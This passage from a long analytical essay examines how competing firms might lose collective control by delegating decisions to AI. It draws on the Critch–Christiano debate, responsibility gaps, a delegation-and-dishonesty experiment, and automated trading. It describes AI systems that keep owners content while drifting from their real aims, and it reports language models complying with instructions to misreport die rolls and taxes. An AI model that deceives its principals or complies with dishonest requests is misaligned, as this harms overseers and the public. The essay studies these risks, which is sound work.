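Critch answered by describing how a board might lose control of an AI system that obeyed it. At first, the board meets the AI chief executive regularly to check that its decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without the meetings. The system may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they have no agreement to do so, and competition law may discourage one. Critch also warned against treating nearly perfect alignment as perfect, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

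Christiano would not call such a system aligned. He thought that an AI that kept its owners content with each decision while drifting further from what they really wanted was a central example of what alignment research tries to prevent. A week after Critch's post, he published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. He described his story as similar in many ways to Critch's, but its title presents the disaster as a failure of alignment.

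Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much anyone gains by neglecting human interests. Christiano thought the gain was tiny. He estimated that if people save 99% of their income on average, someone who saves only 95% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If fortunes grow in proportion to saving, the loss is closer to a third, which makes his case slightly stronger. Critch replied that small advantages could add up without alarming regulators, and that the production sectors of rival societies might cooperate with one another better than the societies did. Christiano saw no reason to expect better cooperation, because an American company that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose ground to one that charged for them.

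Christiano estimates the cost of looking after people, which could be small even if keeping people in charge is expensive. Keeping loan officers, for example, costs a lender 3 million out of a possible 13 million even when no rival has delegated. A lender that delegates every decision can still pay its shareholders, but the payments don't help anyone change how the country lends. Christiano's reply is therefore stronger against Critch's story of extinction than against the claim that people could lose collective control.

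Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that governments would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than $54 trillion of a world total of over $130 trillion. These states had regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. With honest AI advisers, their leaders would know that they would die too, and there were few enough of them to strike a bargain. Critch was less confident. He guessed that there was at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep giving up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

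Rohin Shah, who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, concluded that Critch's and Christiano's stories each depended on both misaligned AI and poor coordination, and that eliminating or greatly reducing either problem would make the stories implausible. Critch agreed. Christiano accepted that the ability to coordinate matters in almost any story about human extinction, but he thought alignment research was the easiest way to make progress on this one.

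Unlike Critch's story, the ten lenders' case involves only one of the two failures. Any lender can switch off its software tomorrow, and making the software more obedient would not add to that ability. The owners in Critch's story eventually can't stop their own companies, so AI that reliably obeyed them might save them.

### Faithful representatives for everyone

The disagreement returned in 2025, after Kulveit and his co-authors published their argument about gradual disempowerment. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt and others doubted that people would lose their influence if everyone had an AI representative that advised them honestly and looked after their interests. Before accepting a new way of running a company or government, people could ask their representatives whether it would leave them powerless, and reject it if so. One defender of this view added that coordination problems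 might be an exception. The ten lenders face that kind of problem, since each board could know what was going to happen and still gain by delegating.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that because the process is slow, people will understand it better as it unfolds and can use powerful AI to respond. It adds that if everyone were about to lose all their power, they would have an enormous incentive to prevent it. The post therefore suggests that researchers could leave much of the work until later. A critic of such optimism pointed to climate change, where broad scientific agreement has not produced enough action. Waiting would also be risky for the ten lenders, whose last trainers leave at the end of year five whether or not anyone has noticed the problem by then.

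The *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author who gave the example of AI diplomats in an arms race also offered a comparison with monkeys that live in a valuable forest beside a city, where people make all the important decisions. Some people represent the monkeys faithfully, while others pursue only their own growth and security. The faithful representatives can't always earn money as freely as the others, so they gradually become a small and weak group. Companies bid more for the land, and the government taxes it more heavily. Eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and rent uses up what they have left.

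None of the representatives betrays the monkeys, so the comparison shows how faithful representation could fail. But it assumes that representing someone else is a lasting disadvantage, which Christiano disputed in 2021. The co-author thought the important question was whether collective-action problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together, and was unsure of the answer.

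Stefan Torges (2021), in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, argues that several AI systems could fail to reach a bargain, with disastrous results, even if each was aligned, and that people cannot safely rely on the systems to solve this problem themselves. He thinks developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted AI systems that come after them.

For the lenders, the answer depends on what a representative can do. A representative that can only give advice will tell its board to delegate, because delegating earns 3 million more whatever the others do. If it can also negotiate a contract, inspect the other lenders' records and take a cheat to court, it could save its board 6 million a year. Human lawyers and auditors could do much of the same work more slowly, so in this case AI helps by making coordination faster.

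### Fees and promises

A regulator could charge lenders for delegating. In the original case, any fee above 3 million a year is enough to stop them. Economists would usually recommend a fee of 9 million, because a lender that delegates costs each of the other nine 1 million. The approach goes back to Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920) and is meant to make each firm take account of the harm it does to others.

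The two fees have the same effect if all ten lenders are alike, but not if they differ. Suppose delegating would save one lender 6 million instead of 4 million. After its own 1 million share of the damage, it gains 5 million. It would pay a fee of 3.5 million and delegate, although the ten lenders together would lose 4 million. A fee of 9 million would stop it. A lender with customers scattered across remote villages might save 12 million and would delegate even with the higher fee. That would benefit the lenders as a group, because the saving exceeds the total damage by 2 million.

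With a fee of 9 million, the regulator doesn't need to know how much each lender saves. It does need a good estimate of the damage, and it should add any harm to refused applicants and the wider public. When the shared cost is small, this added harm could determine whether a fee prevents delegation. In that case, each delegation costs the other nine lenders only 1.8 million in total and gains the delegating lender 3.8 million, so a fee would save the officers only if each delegation also did more than 2 million of harm to the public.

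The lenders could also agree among themselves to keep their officers. In the original case, each would gain 3 million by breaking the agreement, so they might add a penalty of 4 million for every year in which a lender delegates. They might not need the penalty if everyone would respond to a breach by delegating permanently. A lender that cheated would then gain 3 million a year until the others noticed and lose 6 million a year afterwards. If it valued next year's money at 90% of this year's, it would keep its promise unless it could hide the breach for more than ten years. But without a penalty, the agreement works only if the lenders trust one another at the start, because if each expects the rest to cheat, they will all delegate.

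In the assurance game, a credible mutual promise is enough to prevent delegation, because no lender gains by being the first to break it. Once all ten have delegated, going back is harder, because the first lender to bring back its officers would lose 6 million a year. The lenders could solve this with an agreement that takes effect only after eight have signed. If those eight bring back their officers, each earns 7 million, not counting the cost of rehiring, and would earn 6 million without officers.

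### What engineers could change

Engineers could still improve the lenders' situation, though not by making the software more obedient. Software that recognised a reliable borrower with an irregular income would give the shopkeeper his loan. Software that explained its decisions well enough to train new loan officers might let the lenders return to human officers after year five. It would also reduce the damage each delegation does to the other lenders. If each delegation cost every other lender less than 0.4 million, the ten would no longer regret delegating.

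These improvements might make the outcome acceptable without giving the public any more say in it. A country could end up with excellent lending software, contented borrowers and no practical way to change how the software decides. Other improvements, such as tamper-proof records of which applications a loan officer had really reviewed, would help people act together. But the lenders would still need to agree on a rule before the records could help enforce it.

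A technical fix can be enough to prevent an outcome that depends on a malfunction. Critch's post tells a story about two countries that each threaten to annihilate the other if their AI systems detect an attack. One system makes a mistake, and the war that follows kills everyone. In another version, people monitor the systems but have orders to retaliate, and the result is the same. Either a more reliable detector or an end to the threats would have prevented the war. Critch argues that the war could count both as an accident and as the result of the countries' distrust.

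### Whether the dispute is about words

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers proposes a test for whether people disagree about more than a word. They stop using the word and try to state their disagreement without it. If they can find something they still disagree about that was part of the original dispute, the dispute was not merely verbal. If they can't, it probably was. Chalmers allows an exception for concepts so basic that no other words can express them.

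In an example from William James, a man walks around a tree while a squirrel clinging to the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Does the man go around the squirrel? He passes to the north, east, south and west of it, but he never gets behind it. Once everyone agrees on those facts, there is nothing left to argue about.

Suppose one official says that people have lost control of lending, and another says that the ten lenders have only failed to cooperate. If neither may use the word "control", they will probably agree that any lender can switch off its software, that a refused applicant can't find anyone able to change the decision, and that all ten would earn more by returning to loan officers together. They might still disagree about some of these questions:

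- Will anyone be able to train loan officers in five years' time?
- Would the legislature act if enough voters complained?
- How should the shopkeeper's loan weigh against lower interest rates for other borrowers?

Better evidence could help with the questions about the trainers and the legislature, but it would not settle how much the shopkeeper matters, because that is a disagreement about values. If the officials agree on all three questions, they are probably arguing only about what to call the situation.

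Critch and Christiano disagree partly about the word "aligned". Critch was willing to call the AI systems in their stories aligned in some sense and Christiano was not, so one commenter thought the difference between the stories was just semantic. If they stopped using the word, both could describe a system that satisfies its board from day to day and ends up doing things the board would never have wanted. But they would still disagree about whether companies gain much by neglecting human interests, and about which problem new researchers should work on.

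Another commenter suggested that they might also disagree about how much work it takes to check on an AI system. If a small team can do it in a couple of days, a board that skips the check is mainly giving in to competition. If it takes a large share of the effort that went into training the system, engineers have more to fix. Researchers can measure how much work the check takes without deciding what "aligned" means.

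The dispute over representatives is also partly about what "alignment" means. A defender of the gradual disempowerment argument said that the argument doesn't depend on misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves. The same person accepted that alignment would solve the problem if it meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. A sceptic who uses the second meaning could agree with all of this and still say that alignment is enough. If both sides stopped using the word, they would still have to settle whether faithful representatives can get rivals to cooperate.

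Officials cannot always ban a word, because it may be in the law they have to apply.

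## Who is responsible when many firms delegate

By year six, a shopkeeper in the ten lenders' country has two complaints. One lender's software refused him a loan he would have repaid, and the country no longer has anyone who could train people to judge such loans differently. It is hard to say who is to blame for either, though the reasons differ.

The loss of trainers is a *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contributed a little to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The refused loan may involve a *responsibility gap*, a harm that someone should answer for even though no one meets the conditions for being responsible. Such gaps usually arise because a machine did something that nobody could predict or control. If the lenders had sent their loan decisions to call centres abroad instead of buying software, the country would still have lost its loan officers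 through ten separate choices. But there would be no responsibility gap, because a person would have refused the shopkeeper.

The problem of many hands is often the moral side of a collective-action failure. Piazza (2021) observes in *Collective Responsibility in the Cooperative Governance of Climate Change* that economists treat climate change as a tragedy of the commons, while ethicists treat it as a problem of many hands.

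### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political scientist Dennis Thompson wrote that so many officials contribute to a government policy that it is difficult to hold any of them responsible. People usually blame either whoever is in charge or everyone together, but Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to judge each person separately. His *Designing Responsibility* (2017) says people are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion.

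Thompson recommends describing the outcome precisely. Perhaps nobody caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but particular people skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Similarly, no single board caused the country to lose its loan officers. But if a board learned in year five that its last trainer was leaving and voted against paying her to stay, the directors who voted that way are easy to identify. Thompson accepts that this method has limits, because the harm can be far greater than the faults of everyone involved combined.

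The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) summarise the four barriers to accountability that she identified: many people contribute to a system, developers treat bugs as unavoidable, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it.

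The shopkeeper could face all four barriers at once. An employee tells him that the system made the decision. The lender sends him to the supplier, whose engineers say that all software makes mistakes and whose contract excludes liability for them. Each engineer wrote only a small part of the system. Courts need not accept these answers. In 2024, Air Canada argued in effect that its website chatbot was responsible for its own misleading advice, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

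*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), by Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart, defines the problem more strictly. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, it arises when it is reasonable to hold a group responsible for an outcome but unreasonable to hold any individual responsible. The group can be an unorganised "occasional collection" of people who have no common aim but could reasonably be expected to form one to prevent harm. The ten lenders fit this description well, since they could have met.

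Van de Poel and his co-authors also distinguish several kinds of responsibility. People can be obliged to bring something about, or show the virtue of taking on such obligations with good judgement. After a harm, they may have to account for it, deserve blame for it or be liable to pay for it. A lender might therefore owe the shopkeeper an explanation, or even money, without deserving blame.

On the stricter definition, the lenders' case is a problem of many hands only if nobody on any of the ten boards is individually responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) think writers often conclude too quickly that individual responsibility falls short in such cases. The boards' two main excuses are that restraint would have made no difference and that competition left them no choice.

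### "It would have happened anyway"

Under the original payoffs, one lender would have made a difference by keeping its officers. Each of the other nine would then have earned 5 million a year instead of 4 million. That lender might also have approved the shopkeeper's loan, and could have continued to train officers for the others to hire later.

A firm's excuse that its own choice makes no difference is more plausible if there is a threshold. Suppose a country can train loan officers only while at least three lenders employ them, because fewer would not send enough students to fill a course. If nine of ten lenders delegate, the tenth cannot keep the course open alone.

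In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines 100 villagers who each have 100 beans for lunch. One week, 100 armed bandits each steal one villager's lunch. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every villager. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover argues that when harm comes in degrees, someone who does a hundredth of it is responsible for that hundredth. This reasoning is harder to apply to a training course, which either stays open or closes.

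Derek Parfit discusses such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

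According to Parfit, the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. For the training course, any three lenders would be enough. There are 120 possible groups of three, and each lender belongs to 36 of them, so Parfit's rule does not pick out a single group. But under this rule, no lender has a better claim to innocence than the others.

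Parfit also warns against ignoring small chances. If each of the other nine lenders has an independent 20% chance of keeping its officers, there is about a 30% chance that exactly two of them will, in which case the tenth lender's decision determines whether the course survives. If each has only a 1% chance, the chance that the tenth decides the outcome falls to about 0.3%. The board's excuse therefore depends on what it had reason to expect when it decided, even if it later learns that all nine rivals delegated.

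Thompson adds that if this excuse works for one person, it works for everyone, and then nobody is responsible. He would count an act as a cause if it would have been needed had other people's acts not already been enough to produce the outcome. The tenth lender's delegation counts as a cause on this test because it would have been needed to close the course if two of the other nine lenders had kept their officers.

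In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people can be accountable for a joint action regardless of how much difference their own part makes. He discusses the bomber crews that destroyed Dresden in 1945, some of whom dropped their bombs on a city already in flames. In his view, each was accountable because each intentionally took part in the raid. His argument applies less clearly to the lenders, who had no joint plan and would each have preferred the others to keep their officers. It would apply if they had jointly lobbied against a law requiring human review.

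### "We had no choice"

A *justification* shows that an act was not wrong. An *excuse* shows that a person does not deserve blame for a wrong act. A *mitigating circumstance* only reduces the blame. Competitive pressure can be any of these, so knowing that a lender acted under pressure is not enough to judge it. Knowing whether its choice was voluntary is not enough either, because people can have good excuses for things they do voluntarily.

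Thompson thinks officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not decide which options they had. He thinks we should ask what they could realistically have done within those limits. For example, US regulators may have had to allow oil companies to drill in deep water, but they could have required more spending on safety. Similarly, a lender that had to buy the software could still have kept applicants' right to appeal to someone who could change the decision.

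The financial crisis that began in 2007 provides a real example of this defence. Investment banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate the securities they wanted to sell, and an agency that gave low ratings risked losing its clients to a competitor. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, notes that Moody's, one of these agencies, earned nearly half its revenue from this work in the year before the collapse. He still thinks the agencies could have lowered their ratings earlier. When they eventually did, the results were worse for everyone.

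A lender has the strongest excuse of necessity when refusing to delegate would have put it out of business, it did little to create the competitive pressure, and it did what it still could to limit the harm. In the assurance game, a small family lender whose nine rivals have already delegated could have a good excuse if it warned the regulator and kept a way for applicants to appeal. The first lender to delegate has a weaker excuse because it helped put the others under pressure.

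In the original case, necessity reduces a lender's responsibility but does not remove it. A lender that refused to delegate would have earned 3 million a year less but stayed in business. A board would understandably hesitate to give up that much profit, especially since the other nine lenders would have gained most from its restraint. But the board could have worked for a law that bound every lender, which would have been worth 6 million a year to it, or helped pay for a 1 million training school. Competition might explain why it delegated, but not why it did neither of these things.

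Courts can also hold a firm responsible when it followed common practice. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals case, concerned two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. Radios would have warned the crews, but few tug owners supplied them. Judge Learned Hand still held the two tugs' owners responsible, because a whole industry can be too slow to take a precaution.

### Responsibility for changing the system

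The philosopher Iris Marion Young argued that people can share responsibility for an unjust system without being to blame for it. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), she describes Sandy, a single mother who has to leave her home because a developer is going to convert the building. Sandy can't afford a flat near her work, so she settles for one about 45 minutes' drive away. Then she can't pay the deposit of three months' rent, and she and her children face homelessness. Her landlord, her employer and the letting agents may all have treated her fairly. Young calls this a structural injustice because it results from many people's ordinary actions.

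According to Young, everyone who contributes to such a structure has a responsibility to work with others to change it. How much each should do depends on their power, how much they benefit, their interest in change and their ability to organise with others. In lending, the software supplier has power, and borrowers with lower rates benefit. The shopkeeper has a strong interest in change, and a union of former loan officers could help people organise. Young included victims among those responsible, but this is a responsibility for future action and does not imply blame.

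The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, in her foreword to Young's book, objected that people who keep ignoring this responsibility must eventually deserve blame, because otherwise failing to act would never count against them. Her objection is especially strong for the ten lenders because they have a deadline. If a lender refuses to discuss bringing back loan officers in year three, its refusal is part of the reason no one can bring them back in year six.

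Thompson also links future duties to later blame. He proposes assigning particular people to monitor an organisation and correct faults in its structure. If they fail, investigators know whom to hold responsible, even when many others contributed to the harm. If a country gave an official this job in year one, it would be much easier to judge who was responsible for the loss of its trainers in year six.

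### Machines that nobody could predict

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Manufacturers are traditionally responsible for defects in their products, but a machine that learns can behave in ways its makers cannot predict. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes him as saying that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that Matthias thought society would have to either ban such machines or accept the gap.

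In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued for a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons by ruling out each candidate for responsibility. The programmers might have warned that a weapon could choose wrongly, and its commander could not control the choice. The weapon cannot bear responsibility because punishing it would be meaningless. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses a reply by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that machines usually act together with people. If a lender and its software refuse an applicant together, responsibility can remain with the people who use, supervise or design the software.

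This reply is harder to apply when the people involved belong to different organisations, as *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* points out. The supplier, its engineers and the lender may each control part of the decision. Even a single loan can then involve both a responsibility gap and a problem of many hands.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci showed in 2021 that the term "responsibility gap" covers four different problems. The table gives examples from lending.

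| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | The software wrongly refuses a reliable borrower, and nobody could have foreseen the error. |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the action to those affected | The lender's employee can't tell the shopkeeper why the software refused him. |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to citizens | The regulator can't explain why it approved the software. |
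| Active responsibility | People who understand their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | Engineers think lenders check for mistaken refusals, while lenders think engineers do. |

A lender could reduce the last three gaps with training, better records and a clear division of duties, but there might still be nobody to blame for an unforeseeable error.

Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps are a serious problem. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that we have several ways of holding people responsible, including asking them to correct their conduct in future. Peter Königs (2022) thinks those who believe in the gap have not explained clearly when it occurs or why it should worry us. *Diffused responsibility*, an article about AI systems that advise doctors, argues that gaps result from badly managed responsibility and that better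 management can prevent them.

Johannes Himmelreich and Sebastian Köhler (2022) see the dispute as partly about what "responsibility" should mean. They suggest choosing a meaning by asking why we care about responsibility. A court that wants to compensate the shopkeeper may need a different concept from a friend who wants to know whom to resent.

In 2016, John Danaher warned that responsibility gaps can be dangerous, because people harmed by robots might want to punish someone when nobody deserves it, which could lead them to look for scapegoats. He later argued that some gaps are welcome, because machines could relieve people of tragic choices, in which every option involves a serious moral loss. Suppose a lender can make only one more loan and has two equally deserving applicants. Letting software choose might spare a loan officer some guilt. But this argument for gaps doesn't apply when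 a lender refuses a reliable borrower by mistake, because that error is avoidable.

### Answering without being at fault

Baum and colleagues try to close the gap with Maximilian Kiener's idea of *strict moral answerability*. People are answerable if others may demand that they explain and justify what happened, and strictly answerable if this holds even when they are not at fault. People who give a good justification or excuse do not deserve blame, but they still owed others an answer.

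The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot answer for a harm if they had no opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it. Kiener replies that a manager may be unable to stop the particular mistake that loses the shopkeeper his loan, because she cannot foresee it. But she could take precautions against mistakes of that kind, for example by testing the software on applicants with irregular incomes. For Kiener, that earlier opportunity is enough to make her answerable, even if she took every reasonable precaution.

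Baum and colleagues also reject the idea that each person bears less responsibility when more people share it. The manager can be fully answerable for the refusal, and so can the software supplier if its product failed to follow her rules. This view is useful against companies that blame each other, but Baum and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't determine who must pay the shopkeeper or how much.

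Strict answerability works less well for the country's lost ability to train loan officers. What a person is answerable for depends on their role, and a lender's manager may have no duty to protect the nation's supply of trainers. Someone first has to be given that duty, as Thompson recommends.

### Who answers for the lenders' decisions

The lender should answer first for the shopkeeper's wrongly refused loan, because it chose the software, set the target and benefited from making decisions more cheaply. A 2023 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog notes that a computer cannot consider information it isn't built to receive. If the software could not consider the shopkeeper's good local reputation, one person decided to build it that way and another decided to use it. The post also warns that human lenders make biased decisions, so the refusal was not necessarily wrong just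 because a loan officer might have approved him.

The supplier should also be held responsible if it hid a defect or failed to test for an obvious one. The employee who reads out the decision should not take the blame, since she cannot change it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a position a *moral crumple zone*. AIhub explains that it absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

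No single lender is responsible for all of the country's lost ability to bring back loan officers, but all ten can be responsible for particular failures. They knew, or should have known, that trainers were leaving and that an agreement would take time to negotiate. In the 2017 version of his argument, Thompson says that an official cannot plead ignorance of a kind of mistake that any competent person would expect. Ignorance is therefore a poor excuse for a board that never counted its remaining trainers.

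The regulator shares the blame if it had the power to act and either knew about the problem or should have known. If it had asked the legislature for access to the lenders' records or the power to impose fines and been refused, it would have a good excuse, and the responsibility would move to the legislators who refused. Competition gives the regulator less of an excuse than it gives a lender, because a regulator that required human review would not lose customers to a rival. It could still fear that lenders would move to a country with looser rules.

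In his study of the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, Thompson thinks officials at the US agency in charge of offshore drilling may be as responsible as many people at the oil company BP, because the agency granted many exceptions and overlooked many violations. It did so partly because it had to promote drilling as well as regulate it. A financial regulator that also had to encourage lenders to use AI would face a similar conflict.

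He recommends separating such duties and adding a council of citizens who see the industry differently from its experts. He also describes a proposal for an independent board to assign rating agencies to banks. The US Senate adopted it, but Congress dropped it from the final law. The banks would still have paid the agencies, but they could not have chosen the one most likely to please them. A similar board could assign auditors to the ten lenders' software.

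### Whether delegation makes people less honest

Delegating a decision can also make it easier to benefit from a wrong without quite ordering it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments testing this, grouped into four main studies. In the first, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls and earned one to six cents for each number reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had seen.

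Some participants reported the numbers themselves. Others had to delegate to a simple computer program by writing a rule for each number, choosing example data to train the program, or setting a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study of 801 people, participants in the delegation groups could choose whether to delegate, and the results below include only those who did. The percentages of honest participants were very similar in the two studies.

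| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75% |
| Chose training data | About 50% |
| Set a goal on a dial | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make people feel less bad about cheating, because they don't have to say what they want the machine to do. The figures are not perfectly comparable, however. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who chose the setting next to it counted as a partial cheat. The main result still held when the researchers compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest groups.

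The second study provides less support for the idea that people delegate *in order to* cheat. Köbis and colleagues expected more people to delegate when their instructions could be vague, but about half delegated whichever method of giving instructions was available.

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and AI agents. About a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between the two kinds of agent. In this study and a fourth about reporting income for tax, people who were told to cheat fully complied roughly 25% to 40% of the time, while four AI language models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Explicitly forbidding the models to misreport sharply reduced their compliance, but newer models may behave differently.

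None of this shows that competition makes firms cheat more when they delegate. Participants acted alone for small sums, their earnings did not depend on what rivals did, and no board, auditor or regulator was watching. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks had no social element, such as an opportunity to collude. The ten lenders also did not lie or ask their software to lie. The closest parallel to the dial is a lender's target for defaults, since both let people ask for a result without saying how to achieve it. It would take another experiment to find out whether directors take less care over refusals when they set a target.

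Köbis and colleagues suggest that people should always have the option not to delegate. In both their third and fourth studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future. This option is easier to give to someone reporting dice rolls than to a lender whose rivals have already delegated.

### Responsible people without control

People may no longer control lending even if investigators can identify everyone responsible for what happened to it. A drunk driver may be unable to control her car when it hits a pedestrian, but she is responsible because she had control earlier, when she could have decided not to drink or not to drive.

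In the same way, the ten boards can be responsible in year eight for decisions they made in year one. Each could have refused to delegate, and together they could have agreed to keep some trainers. Finding them at fault would therefore support the claim that they once had a choice, but it would not settle whether anyone could bring back loan officers now.

Under strict answerability, the fact that someone must answer for a decision is even weaker evidence that she controlled it. A manager may have to explain an unforeseeable loan refusal because she could have taken precautions beforehand, even though she could not have prevented that particular refusal. A rule that made one person answer for every lending decision would give applicants someone to question, but it would not by itself give that person the power to change anything.

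We also cannot infer that people lost control from the fact that nobody is to blame. A lender might take every reasonable precaution, refuse a reliable applicant because of an unforeseeable error, and reverse the decision the next morning. People would still have control in this case, even though nobody would deserve blame.

Van de Poel and Sand, in *Responsibility beyond Control*, describe a related paradox. Technology has increased people's collective control over nature and society but has also created risks they can hardly control. People can therefore be responsible for creating a situation they can no longer change. In year eight, a court could order all ten lenders to pay compensation, but the country would still have nobody to train a loan officer.

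## Testing the judgement on automated trading and pricing

In stock trading and retail pricing, real competing firms have handed decisions to software, and researchers have had years to study the results. Most of this software is much simpler than the lenders' system. It isn't general-purpose AI, so most of the official definitions exclude both markets. The programs described here also didn't resist their owners, so if people lost control of either market, the loss was passive.

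### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-known failure of automated trading lasted less than half an hour. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint staff report by the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate US futures and securities.

American share prices had already fallen about 4% that day amid worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures that follow the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how fast the sale went.

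High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and then sold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading counted as volume, so the fund's program sold faster. The price of the contract fell more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

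At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover. Trading in individual shares was still disrupted, because many firms' programs had stopped trading after the sudden fall, and the only quotes available for some orders were placeholders that nobody had expected to use. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a cent and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3 p.m., and the main indices closed about 3% down.

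Each firm largely kept control of its own program, because it could still switch it off, but for about 20 minutes nobody controlled the programs' combined effect. The fund's program followed its immediate instruction, to stay at 9% of volume, but not the underlying aim of selling at a sensible price. Competition did not force the fund to use it. On an earlier occasion the company had sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, using both staff and programs that took account of price and time. On 6 May it sold the same number in about 20 minutes.

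The regulators' emphasis on this one sale is open to dispute. The Chicago exchange objected that the fund's orders were a small share of that day's trading. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing, on that day and others, large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year, but this did not settle how much he had contributed to the crash.

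### The race for speed

The crash was brief, but firms in the same market compete constantly on speed. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim measured part of this competition in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). An E-mini contract in Chicago and a fund in New York that holds the S&P 500 shares should move together. When the Chicago price moves, the New York price is out of date for an instant, and the first firm to trade on it makes an almost certain profit. The typical opportunity lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011. The typical profit per opportunity hardly changed, so firms had spent heavily on faster connections only to take the same profit sooner. Budish and his co-authors estimated the total profit at about $75 million a year for this one pair of assets.

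They blame the way exchanges work. An exchange processes orders one at a time in order of arrival, so one firm has to be first even if all of them see the news at the same instant and have identical equipment.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that six equally fast firms share a prize of 60 million a year, and a faster connection costs 5 million a year. If none of them buys it, each earns 10 million. If only one buys it, that firm wins the whole prize and earns 55 million. If all six buy it, they are equally fast again and each earns 5 million. A firm that refused while the others bought would earn nothing. Each firm therefore earns more by buying, whatever the others do, but they all earn less than if none had bought. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the original ten-lender case.

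Until recently nobody could say how common such races were, because ordinary market data omit the losers' failed orders. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used London Stock Exchange messages that include them. Their data covered 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, included 2.2 billion messages. The average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

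The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. Six firms won 82% of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that racing costs other traders 0.53 hundredths of a percent of the value they trade. The usual cost of trading immediately, measured as the gap between the price a trader pays and the middle of the market, was just over 3 hundredths of a percent. The ratio of these two figures gives their main result, that ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper. Applied to share markets worldwide, their figures suggest that about $5 billion a year is at stake, though this extrapolates from nine weeks of London data to many markets they did not observe.

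Aquilina and colleagues accept that the move from human to electronic trading clearly made trading cheaper, mostly in its early years. Delegating trades was probably a good bargain for most investors, even though the race for speed added waste. A firm that offers prices to other traders all day could hardly have refused to automate, since faster rivals would have traded against every price it was slow to change. But on accounts of voluntariness based on serious harm, its owners were rarely forced to automate, because they could have put their money into another business.

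### Do trading halts show that people kept control?

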